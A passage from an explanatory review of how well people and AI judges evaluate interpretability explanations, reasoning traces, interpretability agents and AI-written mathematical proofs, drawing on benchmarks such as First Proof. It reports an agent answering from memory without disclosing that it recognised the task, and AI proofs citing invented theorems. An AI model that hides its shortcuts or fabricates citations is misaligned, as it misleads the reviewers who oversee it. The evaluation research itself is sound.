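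Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this mainly by how BERT arranges sentences. It gives similar sentences similar activations, so the ten sentences furthest in any direction tend to be close together and share a topic. The four collections also occupy separate regions, so the sentences grouped together in a new collection are different. Some neurons do track something more general. Within a single collection, in 23% to 30% of the neuron and word pairs that the researchers examined, the word became steadily more or steadily less frequent as the neuron's activation rose. Only 7.4% of pairs showed a steady trend in both the novels and the Wikipedia question-answering passages.

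A label can also fit every example and still not describe how the model uses the neuron, because examples show only when the neuron fires. For instance, a neuron may fire on every year in a text even though the model never uses it to work with dates.

### Scoring a label by its predictions

Bills and colleagues did not rely on whether labels looked right. Their method, known as simulate-and-score, hides the activations and gives a model only the label and some passages. The model predicts how strongly the neuron will fire on each token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations:

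$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar{a})(\hat{a}_t-\bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat{a}_t-\bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

Here *a* is the actual activation on token *t*, *â* is the predicted one, and the bars mark averages. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the neuron's activation, and 0 means they are unrelated. This method is a form of forward simulation in which a model makes the predictions instead of a person.

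OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement, as reposted by AI Singapore in 2024, that the "vast majority" of the explanations score poorly and that GPT-4 writes worse ones than people do. Only about 1,700 neurons, or 0.6%, had explanations that scored at least 0.8. Bills and colleagues considered explanations at that level to account for most of a neuron's strongest activity. Huang and colleagues drew their 300 explanations from this group.

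They also showed how an explanation can score highly despite a serious error. The score came from only ten passages, five that activate the neuron most strongly and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The top passages all contain "2000", so the label predicts them well. The error shows up only if one of the five random passages contains "2001". If one passage in a thousand contains it, the chance of that is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%, so the label will almost always get a perfect score even though half of what it covers is wrong.

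Huang and colleagues therefore tested each label in both directions. They had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that the label covered, put them into sentences, and checked whether the neuron fired. They also searched a large body of text for phrases that made the neuron fire, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the label covered them. They checked these test sentences by hand, found over 95% valid, and removed those that were wrong or ambiguous.

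The neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and one labelled as responding to four-digit years fired on "1959" but not on "2003". Overall, a neuron fired on 64% of the phrases its label covered (the label's precision), and the label covered 50% of the phrases that made the neuron fire (its recall). The F1 score, a standard combination of the two, averaged 0.56, compared with zero for labels paired with random neurons. The labels therefore contained real information, but not enough to rely on.

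Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing, which made their recall test strict and their precision test lenient. Bills and colleagues claimed only that a high-scoring label covers a neuron's strongest activity, so a missed weak response need not contradict them. In the precision test, even a faint response to "Thursday" would have counted in the label's favour. The 36% of covered phrases that produced no response at all are therefore the clearer failure.

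Among these 300 labels, the simulation score had a correlation of −0.1 with the F1 score, so a reader could not use the simulation score to choose the most reliable of these top-scoring labels. It could still be useful across a wider range of scores, because these labels all scored between 0.8 and 1, and a narrow range weakens any correlation.

### Testing for causes

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the labelled neurons affected the model's output. Given the prompt "The year after 2023 is", GPT-2 XL continues with 2024. The researchers replaced a neuron's activation with the value it takes when the prompt says 2000 instead of 2023. If the model uses that neuron to represent the year, its output should change to 2001. They ran similar tests on tasks involving numbers, verbs, times and places, using neurons whose labels mentioned the relevant concept.

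On most tasks, swapping the neurons with the highest-scoring labels changed the model's answers about as often as swapping random neurons. Only labels about numbers did better than chance. Swapping neurons whose activations most closely followed the relevant words had much larger effects, so relevant neurons existed, but choosing by label mostly missed them.

Bad labels may not be the only cause of these failures. Huang and colleagues found no task where changing one neuron was enough to change the model's behaviour, and the effects they found required hundreds of neurons. If a concept is spread across that many neurons, no label for a single neuron could pass the test. Vague wording is also a problem. More than 30% of the labels in OpenAI's set contain the phrase "related to", and a label such as "mentions of pizza and related food items" leaves it unclear whether the neuron should fire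 on "lasagne".

Interventions may mislead too, though researchers disagree about this. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues argued that methods which intervene on combinations of neurons can create an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues, including four of the five researchers who tested the GPT-2 XL labels, responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They showed that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under Makelov's definition, and argued that the illusions his team reported in practice came from how it had trained and evaluated the method. More data cannot fully settle the dispute, because it is partly over what should count as an illusion.

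### Good scores for random networks

By 2024, most of this work had moved from neurons to SAE features. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) asked whether labels for those features would score well even if the language model had learned nothing. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and on copies of those models with random parameters. They then used a model to write labels for 100 features from each SAE.

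They scored the labels with fuzzing, an alternative to simulation that takes less compute. A model judge reads the label and a passage with some tokens marked, then decides whether the label describes the marked tokens. The score is the area under the ROC curve.

In the largest model, features from the trained and random networks got overlapping scores across the layers. Scores were close to chance in a control where each token reached the network as fresh random noise every time it appeared, so the method does not give good scores to everything. Unlike the control, the random networks always received the same input for the same token, so a sparse autoencoder (SAE) could still find features that fired on a single token.

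Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity spread over different tokens. In trained models it spread more widely in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract concepts, while in random networks it stayed concentrated on one or a few tokens. A label that says a feature responds to the word "river" may therefore be correct in a random network, but its high score would not be evidence that the model had learned a concept.

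However, Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that label scores clearly separated trained from random single-layer networks, and Heap and colleagues also found a wider gap in their smallest models. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs recovered much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that chess is unlike language, where a useful concept often corresponds to a rare word. They also accept that a random network performs a simple computation, which an SAE might describe faithfully. They therefore object to using average scores as proof of discovery, not to SAEs themselves.

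*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that heatmaps and even causal analyses, like SAEs, can produce plausible explanations of random networks. The title refers to a study in which researchers showed a dead salmon in a brain scanner pictures of people in social situations and, using the standard analyses of the time, found "brain activity" related to social emotions. The paper argues that researchers should test every explanation against a stated alternative and report how uncertain they are.

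### Scores that don't depend on the label

Later work has examined the scoring itself. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) applied two basic checks to commonly used scoring methods and found that most failed at least one, including scoring on a mixture of top and random examples, as Bills and colleagues did. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) varied the text collection and other choices, and concluded that these affect scores more than the differences between SAE designs that the scores are supposed to measure.

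Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, shows that a scorer can do well on a fuzzing test without using the label. Neuronpedia, a public website for SAE features, stores fuzzing tests in which each example of a firing feature is a 17-token excerpt cut around the strongest activation, so the strongest activation is on the middle token in 91.3% of these excerpts. Chen tried the rule "answer yes if the middle token is marked" on tests of 500 GPT-2 features. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on positive and negative examples) was 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the labels.

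The first of those figures is less certain than it appears because Neuronpedia did not store which tokens were marked, and Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the software. If the marks on negative examples were instead placed at random, the rule would score 0.880, and its advantage over the models could be due to chance. A different rule, which only counts the marks and does not depend on where they were placed in negative examples, scored 0.969.

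These results don't show that the models ignored the labels. The middle-token rule and the right answer disagreed on only 16 items per model, and on those the models rarely followed the rule. Chen also built a fairer simulation test from excerpts cut at random points. On 49 features, the predictions of a commercial model called Jev had a correlation of 0.331 with the actual activations when it was given the real labels, and 0.013 when the labels were shuffled between features. The labels clearly helped it predict activations, though far from perfectly. The work is a single-author preprint, but it makes a recommendation that is easy to adopt, which is to report each score beside the best score that a rule can get without reading the label.

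Using people instead of a model as the judge does not remove the problem. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, point out that people in earlier studies judged only whether a label matched the inputs that activated a neuron most. People judging this way would approve the "song titles" label in the example above. The researchers used crowd workers' ratings to help estimate how well labels for neurons in vision models described activations across all inputs, and developed a way to combine several noisy ratings into one judgment.

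### Reading a model's reasoning

Many recent models write out step-by-step reasoning before they answer. This text looks like a record of how the model reached its conclusion, so it seems to need no labels. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether readers can tell which steps influenced later ones.

The study used reasoning that two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, wrote for 15 school-level arithmetic problems. To find out what influenced a sentence, the researchers deleted one earlier sentence at a time and had the model write the target sentence again. If the new sentence meant something different, the deleted one had influenced the original. They switched off the usual randomness in the model's output, so only the deletion could have caused the change.

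Each of the 80 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, answered 50 questions. Each question marked a target sentence and four earlier sentences, only one of which had influenced the target. Participants also saw how the target would have begun without the influential sentence. They picked the right sentence 29% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing, and no participant got more than 48%. Neither a technical background nor familiarity with reasoning text made a detectable difference, and people who took longer over a question were no more likely to get it right.

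How well participants expected to do was also unrelated to how well they did, with a rank correlation of −0.09. Luck explains part of this, as it did for the low-quality heatmaps. Guessing on 50 questions would produce a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, and participants' scores had one of 8.6, which left little variation that they could have predicted.

Agreement between participants did not reliably indicate a correct answer either. On half of the questions, at least 50% of participants chose the same answer, and that answer was right only 40% of the time (the paper's abstract gives 42%). Pooling their answers helped somewhat. Across all the questions, the most popular answer was also right about 40% of the time, compared with 29% for individual participants.

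One of the questions shows why people fail and what the test can miss. In the problem, James runs 60-metre sprints, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." Most readers would probably choose the earlier sentence that mentions the 60 metres. The right answer is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because without it the model begins its next sentence differently. But the problem also gives the length of the sprint, so the model can still find it when the sentence repeating it is deleted. The test therefore counts that sentence as having no influence, although the model may well have used it when it was there.

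The deletion test therefore detects only what the model could not do without, and misses other things it used. It also counts a change in what the model says next the same as a change in how it solves the problem. Levy and colleagues conclude that the models use language in a way that is foreign to people. A safer conclusion is that readers can't predict the effect of editing the reasoning, and so shouldn't trust their impression of which steps mattered.

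Participants were right 37.8% of the time on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning but only 20.9% on Qwen3's, which is worse than guessing. With so few questions per model, it is hard to know how far this would generalise, though scores below chance suggest that readers were following a consistent but wrong idea of how the text worked.

### Grading agents that explain models

In 2026, several groups tested AI agents that do interpretability research. An agent proposes a hypothesis, writes code to test it on a model, and revises it based on the results. The agents usually study a circuit, which is a small set of a model's parts that together perform one task. A well-known circuit in GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

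In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and gave it six circuits that human researchers had already explained. GPT-5, acting as judge, matched each of the agent's descriptions to one of the published ones. The agent did fairly well by this measure, but a simpler system that saw a fixed set of results and couldn't run its own experiments did about as well.

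The researchers then found several reasons to distrust the grades. When they asked Claude about the Mary-and-John circuit without giving it any data, it listed the parts and their functions from memory, and GPT-5 also showed signs of knowing the answer. The agent had never mentioned that it recognised the task. For other circuits, Claude could guess a plausible mechanism from the task alone. The grading makes a correct guess more likely, because the judge chooses from a short list. One of the six circuits has only two published descriptions, so a random match would be right half the time.

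Haklay and colleagues mixed increasing amounts of noise into the experimental results for the Mary-and-John circuit. The agent's performance barely changed until the results were more than 70% noise, then dropped sharply. The drop shows that the agent was using the data and not relying on memory alone. Its performance may have held steady before that point because it was relying on memory, or because it could still make out the pattern through the noise.

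The published answers were also sometimes doubtful. Earlier researchers had described one part of a small Pythia model as attending to the previous token, but when Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary passages, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. A grader who treats the published description as ground truth would mark down an agent that noticed this.

They also proposed a measure that needs no published answer. If two parts do the same job, swapping their internal weights should leave the model's output nearly unchanged. The measure scores how well an agent's grouping of parts fits the results of these swaps. For the Mary-and-John circuit, the experts' groups scored 0.21, the agent's averaged 0.03, and random groups averaged −0.28. The measure checks whether the parts in each group belong together, but not whether the descriptions of the groups are correct.

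*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem of memory by testing agents on 84 circuits whose mechanisms were known because the networks had been trained to follow short programs. Each agent assigned every part of a circuit to one of five categories, described the part's role, and said what task the whole circuit performed. Two model judges compared the descriptions with the known answers and gave half credit for partly correct ones. The lower of the two grades counted.

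| Model behind the agent | Parts in the right category | Quality of descriptions (0 to 1) | Circuits with the right task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% |

The category figures are less impressive than they look, because 72 of the 163 parts belong to one category and an agent that always chose it would be right 44% of the time. An agent could also name the right category but describe the part's role wrongly. Khan and colleagues found that the stronger models usually formed hypotheses that fitted their observations, and more often went wrong afterwards, when they planned an incomplete test or their code failed.

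The grades seem sound. Two people independently rated a sample of 68 descriptions, and the model judges' grades agreed well with theirs (a kappa of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). But the judges were given the right answers, so they only had to decide whether two descriptions meant the same thing, which is much easier than deciding whether a new description is true.

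Reviewers of real research have no such answer key, and often read only the write-up. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) used 30 pieces of interpretability research to test an automated reviewer that also runs a study's code. The reviewer found failures that someone reading only the text would have missed. Some write-ups left out how the data was selected, which the reviewer noticed only when it tried to reproduce the results. In another case, the code meant to validate the results checked whether an item was on a list, not whether it was valid for the task.

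## How well do expert mathematicians judge AI-written proofs?

Expert mathematicians mostly agree with one another about whether an AI-written proof works, and they find errors that a non-specialist would probably miss. It is harder to establish how often they are right, because a proof of a new theorem has no answer key and one expert's opinion is usually checked against another's. This is slow, since peer review of a typical proof takes half a year or more, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*.

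Much of the evidence comes from First Proof, which tests AI systems on research problems with unpublished solutions. It ran three batches of problems in 2026, and its organisers tightened the refereeing each time.

### Claims about the first batch

In February 2026, a team of 11 mathematicians posted ten lemmas from their own unreleased papers and gave AI companies and the public a week to prove them. The team did not formally grade the answers and left mathematicians to discuss them on a message board.

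The organisers had already tried the problems on publicly available models. Scientific American reported that the models wrote confident proofs of all ten, but only those of the ninth and tenth were correct, and a nearly identical proof of the ninth already existed. A reader could not have used the models' confidence to pick out the two correct proofs.

OpenAI posted proofs of all ten problems on 14 February, but it was more selective about which ones it backed. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that at least six, including the proof of problem 2, had "a high chance of being correct" (quoted in The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*). *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which OpenAI published on 20 February, lowered the number to five, because the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis had persuaded the company that its proof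 of problem 2 was wrong.

Five out of six would be a good record for claims of "a high chance", although six claims without numerical probabilities are too few to measure calibration. OpenAI also seems to have distinguished its correct proofs from its incorrect ones well, since Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* later reported that five of OpenAI's ten proofs appeared to be correct, presumably the same five.

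OpenAI based both of its statements on feedback from experts. Its staff also helped the model, sometimes by choosing the best of several attempts or asking it to expand a proof after an expert had commented on it. Despite the expert feedback, the company endorsed an incorrect proof of problem 2. A larger group of mathematicians, including people who knew the real solution, found the error within days.

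Google DeepMind's system Aletheia appeared to solve six problems, but experts disagreed about one of them. The total for all entrants is also uncertain. Moskowitz, in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*, counts at least six solved, while Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto told Scientific American that the models had solved "maybe eight". Moskowitz adds that the organisers found some solutions nearly impossible to check.

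AI-written proofs are hard to judge partly because AI systems make unfamiliar mistakes. Litt said that they cite a published result as if it were stronger than it is, or bury a crucial error in a tedious calculation. Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford University, one of the organisers, said that no person who knew the vocabulary would make some of the errors. Referees can usually take the basics of a human's proof for granted and concentrate on the hard steps, but these mistakes mean they can't do that with an AI-written one.

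### Refereeing in the second batch

For the second batch, the organisers ran the AI systems themselves and recruited referees. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure and summarises the referees' opinions of every solution.

Mathematicians contributed ten problems, each with an unpublished solution of at most eight pages. An expert refereed each solution before the test, and the contributors revised some of them in response. The organisers then gave the problems to four AI systems, which had 24 hours and no human help. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The other three were harnesses, programs that call AI models many times to work on one problem. One harness produced nothing for one problem because of a technical fault, which left 39 AI solutions to grade.

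Thirty referees, three for each problem, met at Harvard on 4 and 5 June. The organisers had recruited them from lists that the problems' authors suggested. Each solution was labelled with an animal's name instead of the name of the system that wrote it. The editors assigned two or three referees to each solution, depending on how intricate it seemed. They relied partly on quick opinions from the problem's author, so first impressions affected how much scrutiny a proof received.

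Referees gave most weight to correctness, but also commented on novelty, exposition and citations. They chose one of four verdicts:

- essentially flawless, if their only objections were about style;
- minor revisions, if the proof had a few errors that someone could readily correct;
- major revisions, if the strategy was reasonable but a flaw in carrying it out would take significant work to repair;
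- reject, if they saw no clear way to save the strategy.

Some referees were unsure where minor revisions ended and major ones began. The editors told them to imagine a mathematician who knew the field repairing the error. If the referee was confident enough in that repair to see no need to review it, the verdict should be minor revisions. The editors also said that a comprehensible and correct proof should receive at least that verdict, however bad its writing or citations. An editorial board then turned the recommendations into a single decision for each solution, with these totals:

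| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| UCLA harness | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| All | 5 | 12 | 3 | 19 |

The organisers counted the first two verdicts as passes. By that standard, 17 of the 39 solutions passed, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. The Princeton team reported that technical faults had corrupted its system's run, so the system may be more capable than its nine rejections suggest.

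Scientific American put the number of solved problems at six or seven, because some answers were close to the threshold for a pass. Problem 3 shows how much a pass can depend on judgment. The problem is to find the probabilities *p* for which a certain inequality holds, and nobody has a complete answer. The contributors' own solution proves the inequality for *p* up to 10⁻⁴⁶, and they suspect that proving it all the way to 1/3 would be very hard. ProofCouncil instead proved it for two families of fractions, one of them apparently new, and showed that it fails for most values above 1/3. All three referees judged the mathematics correct and recommended minor revisions, but they also had to decide how complete an answer needed to be.

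The referees seldom disagreed about verdicts. The editors' summaries describe unanimous recommendations for more than half of the solutions and an outright difference of opinion for only two. In one of those two, the referees differed only over whether to rate the solution essentially flawless or recommend minor revisions.

This is less impressive than it sounds, because many of the cases were easy. At least five of the 19 rejected solutions were explicitly incomplete, and two others gave the wrong answer to a question whose answer the organisers knew. The referees also worked in the same building and could ask one another mathematical questions. The editors told them to do so only for clarification and to reach their own judgments, but their recommendations were less independent than those of referees who never meet.

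### Errors the referees caught

The rejected solutions show what a referee needs to know to find an error. Abouzaid and colleagues label each one by problem and system, so Submission 5C is the attempt at problem 5 by ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (system C).

Problem 5 concerns an equation for a curve that fluctuates at random and gets an extra push wherever it touches zero. The task is to determine whether the equation has at most one invariant measure, a probability distribution over the curve's possible shapes that does not change over time. Submission 5C is presented as a complete proof, but its decisive step misstates a published theorem. It applies the theorem's conclusion to every starting shape, although the theorem allows exceptions.

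The exceptions have a total probability of zero under the invariant measure the proof has already found, but a second invariant measure could be concentrated entirely on them. The whole problem is to rule out a second measure, so the misquotation assumes away the difficulty. All three referees rejected the proof, and the editors remarked that a non-expert would have had trouble isolating the error. To find it, a reader had to compare the exact wording of the theorem and understand why the difference mattered, because checking that the theorem exists would not have exposed the error.

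ChatGPT's attempt at problem 4, Submission 4C, contains a cruder error. Larry Guth of MIT contributed the problem, which concerns maps between four-dimensional boxes. ChatGPT invented a theorem, cited it as a numbered proposition in one of Guth's earlier papers, and deduced the required result from it in a few lines. The invented theorem is essentially the statement that ChatGPT had to prove. All three referees noticed the error. Anyone who opened Guth's paper could have caught it without knowing much geometry, but a reader who trusted the citation would have found nothing wrong with the deduction.

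ChatGPT and the UCLA harness made similar mistakes on problem 3. Each based its proof on two lemmas, a comparison between probability distributions and an estimate for one of those distributions, and attributed both lemmas to papers that do not appear to contain them. The referees constructed a counterexample to the harness's comparison lemma. They also pointed out that a slightly weaker version of ChatGPT's comparison lemma would be a form of an unproved conjecture.

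The harness is built on the same OpenAI model, which may explain the similarity. A reader who saw both proofs might have taken each as support for the other. Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues (2025) report in *IMProofBench* that even different models sometimes arrive independently at the same faulty shortcut, and warn that this can create a false sense of consensus.

Submission 8A is ProofCouncil's attempt at problem 8, which is about matroids, structures that generalise linear independence. The proof relies on a claim that ProofCouncil presented as known, but of the two works it cites for this claim, one proves only a special case and the other is irrelevant. The referees spent a long time on the claim, concluded that it was probably true, and had some ideas for proving it. They agreed that proving it would take substantial work, but disagreed about whether to ask for major revisions or reject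 the submission. The editors rejected it.

The referees agreed that the proof was incomplete but disagreed about how to classify the gap, so verdicts can differ even when referees agree about the mathematics. The line between these two verdicts seems to have been hard to apply consistently. Submission 10C also cites a paper instead of proving its main technical result, but all three of its referees recommended major revisions, though one placed it between major revisions and rejection.

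### Correct proofs that were hard to check

Some of the solutions that passed were nearly as hard to review as the wrong ones. Submission 6B, by the UCLA harness, proves a statement about lattices built from trees. Its three referees found the argument correct and complete, and the editors called it essentially flawless. But one referee warned that its technical arguments were so interleaved and poorly motivated that it was "quite difficult to check line-by-line". Another said the steps were routine to check but gave little conceptual insight.

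A proof rated "essentially flawless" is one in which specialists found no mathematical error, but it may still be hard for someone else to check. Moskowitz reports that some correct solutions were so strange or clunky that a mathematician needed hours to decipher them.

A poor explanation can also accompany a correct proof. Partway through Submission 1A, ProofCouncil describes its strategy for finishing the argument, and one referee thought this description was at best misleading and perhaps false. The technical steps do not depend on it, so the solution passed. Submission 7B uses the word "admissible" throughout without defining it. The referees had to guess that it meant a condition from the problem statement, and on that reading the proof was correct.

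Referees also found that AI systems explained routine steps in detail but rushed through the hardest ones, as Tao had observed of AI-written mathematics generally. Submission 8C, which they rejected, was mostly clear but had only one vague paragraph in place of the crucial step. Long, careful passages are therefore poor evidence that a proof deals with the difficult part.

The rule about correct proofs also led to some verdicts that look generous. Problem 2 adapts a theorem about paper Möbius bands that Richard Schwartz of Brown University had proved a few years earlier. The three solutions that passed all followed his argument closely. ProofCouncil's solution reused his terminology and even his diagram labels without citing him. The editors said that a journal would probably have rejected such a paper immediately if a person had submitted it, but the mathematics was correct, so the solution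 received minor revisions. A pass in this batch is therefore evidence that a proof is correct, but little evidence of other qualities, such as originality or proper citation.

Thirty experts spent two days reading the solutions. That is about one and a half working days of expert time per solution, for texts of at most 12 pages, not counting the editors' later work. At the same rate, a single referee would need about 1,100 working days to read the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October 2026.

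### Separate scores in the third batch

First Proof published the results of its third batch on 14 October 2026. Five systems attempted ten new problems, each with a human solution of at most 12 pages, and about thirty referees met at Carnegie Mellon University on 8 and 9 October to grade the anonymised answers. According to First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), referees now scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, so a badly written proof no longer had to receive the same verdict as one with a small mathematical error. First Proof's press release on the results (2026) adds that the organisers introduced negative scores for wrong answers, to encourage systems to give no answer when they could not find a correct one.

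First Proof reports that ProofCouncil answered nine of the ten problems correctly and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered seven. Every problem had a correct solution from at least one system. Every solution from Humanize, a harness built on the open-weight model Kimi K3, contained major errors.

The separate scores confirm that a correct proof can be poorly written. About a third of ProofCouncil's answers received a negative average score for exposition, although nine out of ten were correct. Referees judged the citations adequate in seven of its answers and in only four of GPT-6 Astra's. A reader who took good writing or careful citation as a sign of correctness would have doubted many correct proofs.

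First Proof describes each of the two leading results as an improvement of two problems since June. This comparison warrants some caution because the problems and the scoring had changed. It also counts seven correct answers for ProofCouncil in June, although only six of its solutions had passed. The seventh is probably the problem on which ProofCouncil's run had failed, since the organisers thought the system would plausibly have received a top verdict on it.

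### How often graders agree

First Proof's summaries describe agreement between referees without measuring it. Schmitt and colleagues, several of whom are also on the ProofCouncil team, measure agreement for IMProofBench, a private collection of 77 research-level problems. The mathematician who wrote each problem grades the AI answers from 0 (no progress) to 3 (a complete solution) without knowing which model wrote them, and records whether each answer contains particular kinds of error.

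To see how much the scores depended on the grader, the researchers had several people grade answers to 43 of the questions, which gave 144 pairs of judgments. The two graders in each pair gave the same score in 56.2% of pairs and were within one point of each other in 89.6%.

Schmitt and colleagues emphasise the second figure and call agreement high, but the standard is lenient. On a four-point scale, two people scoring at random would be within one point of each other 62.5% of the time. The standard also counts a 2 and a 3 as agreement, though these scores differ in whether the proof is complete. That is the most important distinction for someone who wants to know whether a theorem has a proof.

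The graders agreed 93.7% of the time on whether an answer reached the correct end result, which they could often check against the known one. They agreed much less about what was wrong with an argument, and only 66.7% of the time on whether it contained incorrect logic. Graders found logical errors in 40% of the answers by one model, Claude Opus 4.6. Two people who each marked 40% of answers at random would agree 52% of the time, so 66.7% may be only a modest improvement on chance.

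Graders agreed 74.4% of the time on whether an answer contained invented facts, which is surprisingly low for a question that seems factual. Graders can answer it only if they know the literature or search it. When the researchers looked into disagreements, they found that the second grader had sometimes marked a solution incorrect without realising that a result it cited existed and applied.

A referee who has seen several invented theorems has good reason to doubt an unfamiliar one, but that doubt will sometimes lead them to reject a correct proof, which is the opposite of the danger in Submission 4C. Schmitt and colleagues expect this mistake to be rarer among the people who wrote the problems, who know the subject better than the people who graded second. This is plausible, although problem writers may also favour their own route to the answer.

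*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) contains a larger sample from easier mathematics, with 5,062 AI-written proofs of 1,010 competition problems, most of them at high-school level. Thirteen judges, all of whom had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it, labelled each proof correct or incorrect, and they labelled 43% correct. About a tenth of the proofs had two judges, who agreed in 90.4% of these cases.

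The researchers used this figure to estimate how often a single judge is wrong. Two judges agree if both are right or both are wrong. If each is wrong with probability *p*, independently of the other, then

$$0.904 = (1-p)^2 + p^2$$

and *p* is about 5%. The researchers describe this as a low level of noise, but it is close to the lowest error rate that the data allow. Whenever two judges disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong. Disagreement on 9.6% of proofs therefore means that at least 4.8% of the individual judgments were wrong, even if the judges never made the same mistake.

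Judges who miss the same errors could agree just as often but have a higher error rate. If both judges misjudge the same 5% of proofs and err independently on the rest, they could agree 90.4% of the time while each is wrong on about 10% of proofs, twice the published estimate. Double grading cannot distinguish this case from the one the researchers assumed.

After the first several hundred proofs, the grading page showed judges a list of possible problems with each proof, written by the AI model o4-mini. Judges said the list made them faster and more accurate, but it could also have made their mistakes more alike. The researchers found no significant difference in how often judges agreed with o4-mini's own verdicts before and after the list was introduced. This is reassuring about the model's overall influence, but two judges who read the same list could still have overlooked the same unlisted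 error.

Most of the disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error, so clearer instructions could not have prevented them. If all of them arose that way, a single judge would pass roughly 9% of the incorrect proofs. Adding a second, fully independent judge would reduce this to below 1%, which is a strong argument for using two judges who tend to miss different errors.

Judges in the Open Proof Corpus could also mark a judgment as uncertain, and did so for fewer than 3% of the proofs. At least 4.8% of the judgments on double-graded proofs were wrong. If judges expressed doubt about as often on those proofs as on the others, they expressed none in more than a third of their mistakes, even if every uncertain judgment was wrong. The true share is probably higher, because some of the uncertain judgments must have been right.

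Judges could also decline to grade a proof they found too convoluted or outside their expertise, which removed some of the hardest cases from the figures. These error rates may not apply to research mathematics, where referees may face more such cases and the problems are much less familiar than those in school competitions.

### When experts agree, are they right?

Dekoninck and colleagues sometimes treat agreement as accuracy, which is easy to do when expert opinion is the only standard available. They compare AI graders with a human baseline of 90.4%, which is how often two people agreed, although their estimate implies that one person is right about 95% of the time.

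First Proof had slightly more evidence to judge by, because it had a human solution to every problem. The organisers therefore knew which answer was right and could easily reject a proof of the opposite. The human solutions were less useful for judging a correct answer that a system had reached by a different route. ProofCouncil's solution to problem 5, for example, passed as essentially flawless with an approach that the human authors had not used. Their solution shows that the theorem is true, but not that ProofCouncil's argument proves it. The evidence for that is that three specialists read the argument and found no error.

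Rejections usually had firmer support than acceptances. A counterexample to a lemma is enough to justify rejection, as is a cited proposition that doesn't appear in the cited paper, and other people can confirm either without trusting the referee. They cannot confirm in the same way that a referee has overlooked nothing, so a false acceptance is more likely to go unnoticed than a false rejection for an invented citation or a wrong lemma. The one clear reversal in First Proof's history involved a false acceptance. OpenAI had endorsed a proof of problem 2 on expert advice, but other mathematicians rejected it.

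Experts in a small field may also share assumptions, and the people who wrote the problems had suggested the referees. If everyone in the field tends to quote a theorem without one of its conditions, three referees may all accept a proof that does the same. A second opinion is most useful when it comes from someone with different training or a different method of checking.

These verdicts can't show whether the referees' confidence tracked their accuracy, because Abouzaid and colleagues don't mention asking the referees how sure they were. The contributors of problem 8 did state probabilities in advance, but only about how AI systems would perform. They gave a sufficiently advanced system a 60–70% chance of finding the right answer and construction, and a 40–50% chance of verifying it correctly. None of the four solutions passed. One problem isn't enough to show that the forecast was poor,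 especially since three of the four systems shared a base model and may have failed for the same reason.

A verdict of minor revisions comes closest to a statement of the referee's confidence. A referee who chose it because of a mathematical error was predicting that a competent mathematician could repair the error so reliably that nobody would need to check the repair. The organisers could test that prediction by having mathematicians make the repairs and new referees check them.

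## What makes wrong explanations and proofs convincing, and what helps reviewers resist?

Wrong explanations and proofs often persuade reviewers through features that have little to do with correctness. People tend to believe an output more when it comes with an explanation, and when that explanation is long or sounds confident. Training a model on human approval can reward these features. Researchers have tested several aids for reviewers, with modest results, and some seem only to make people more doubtful of everything they read.

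### The presence of an explanation

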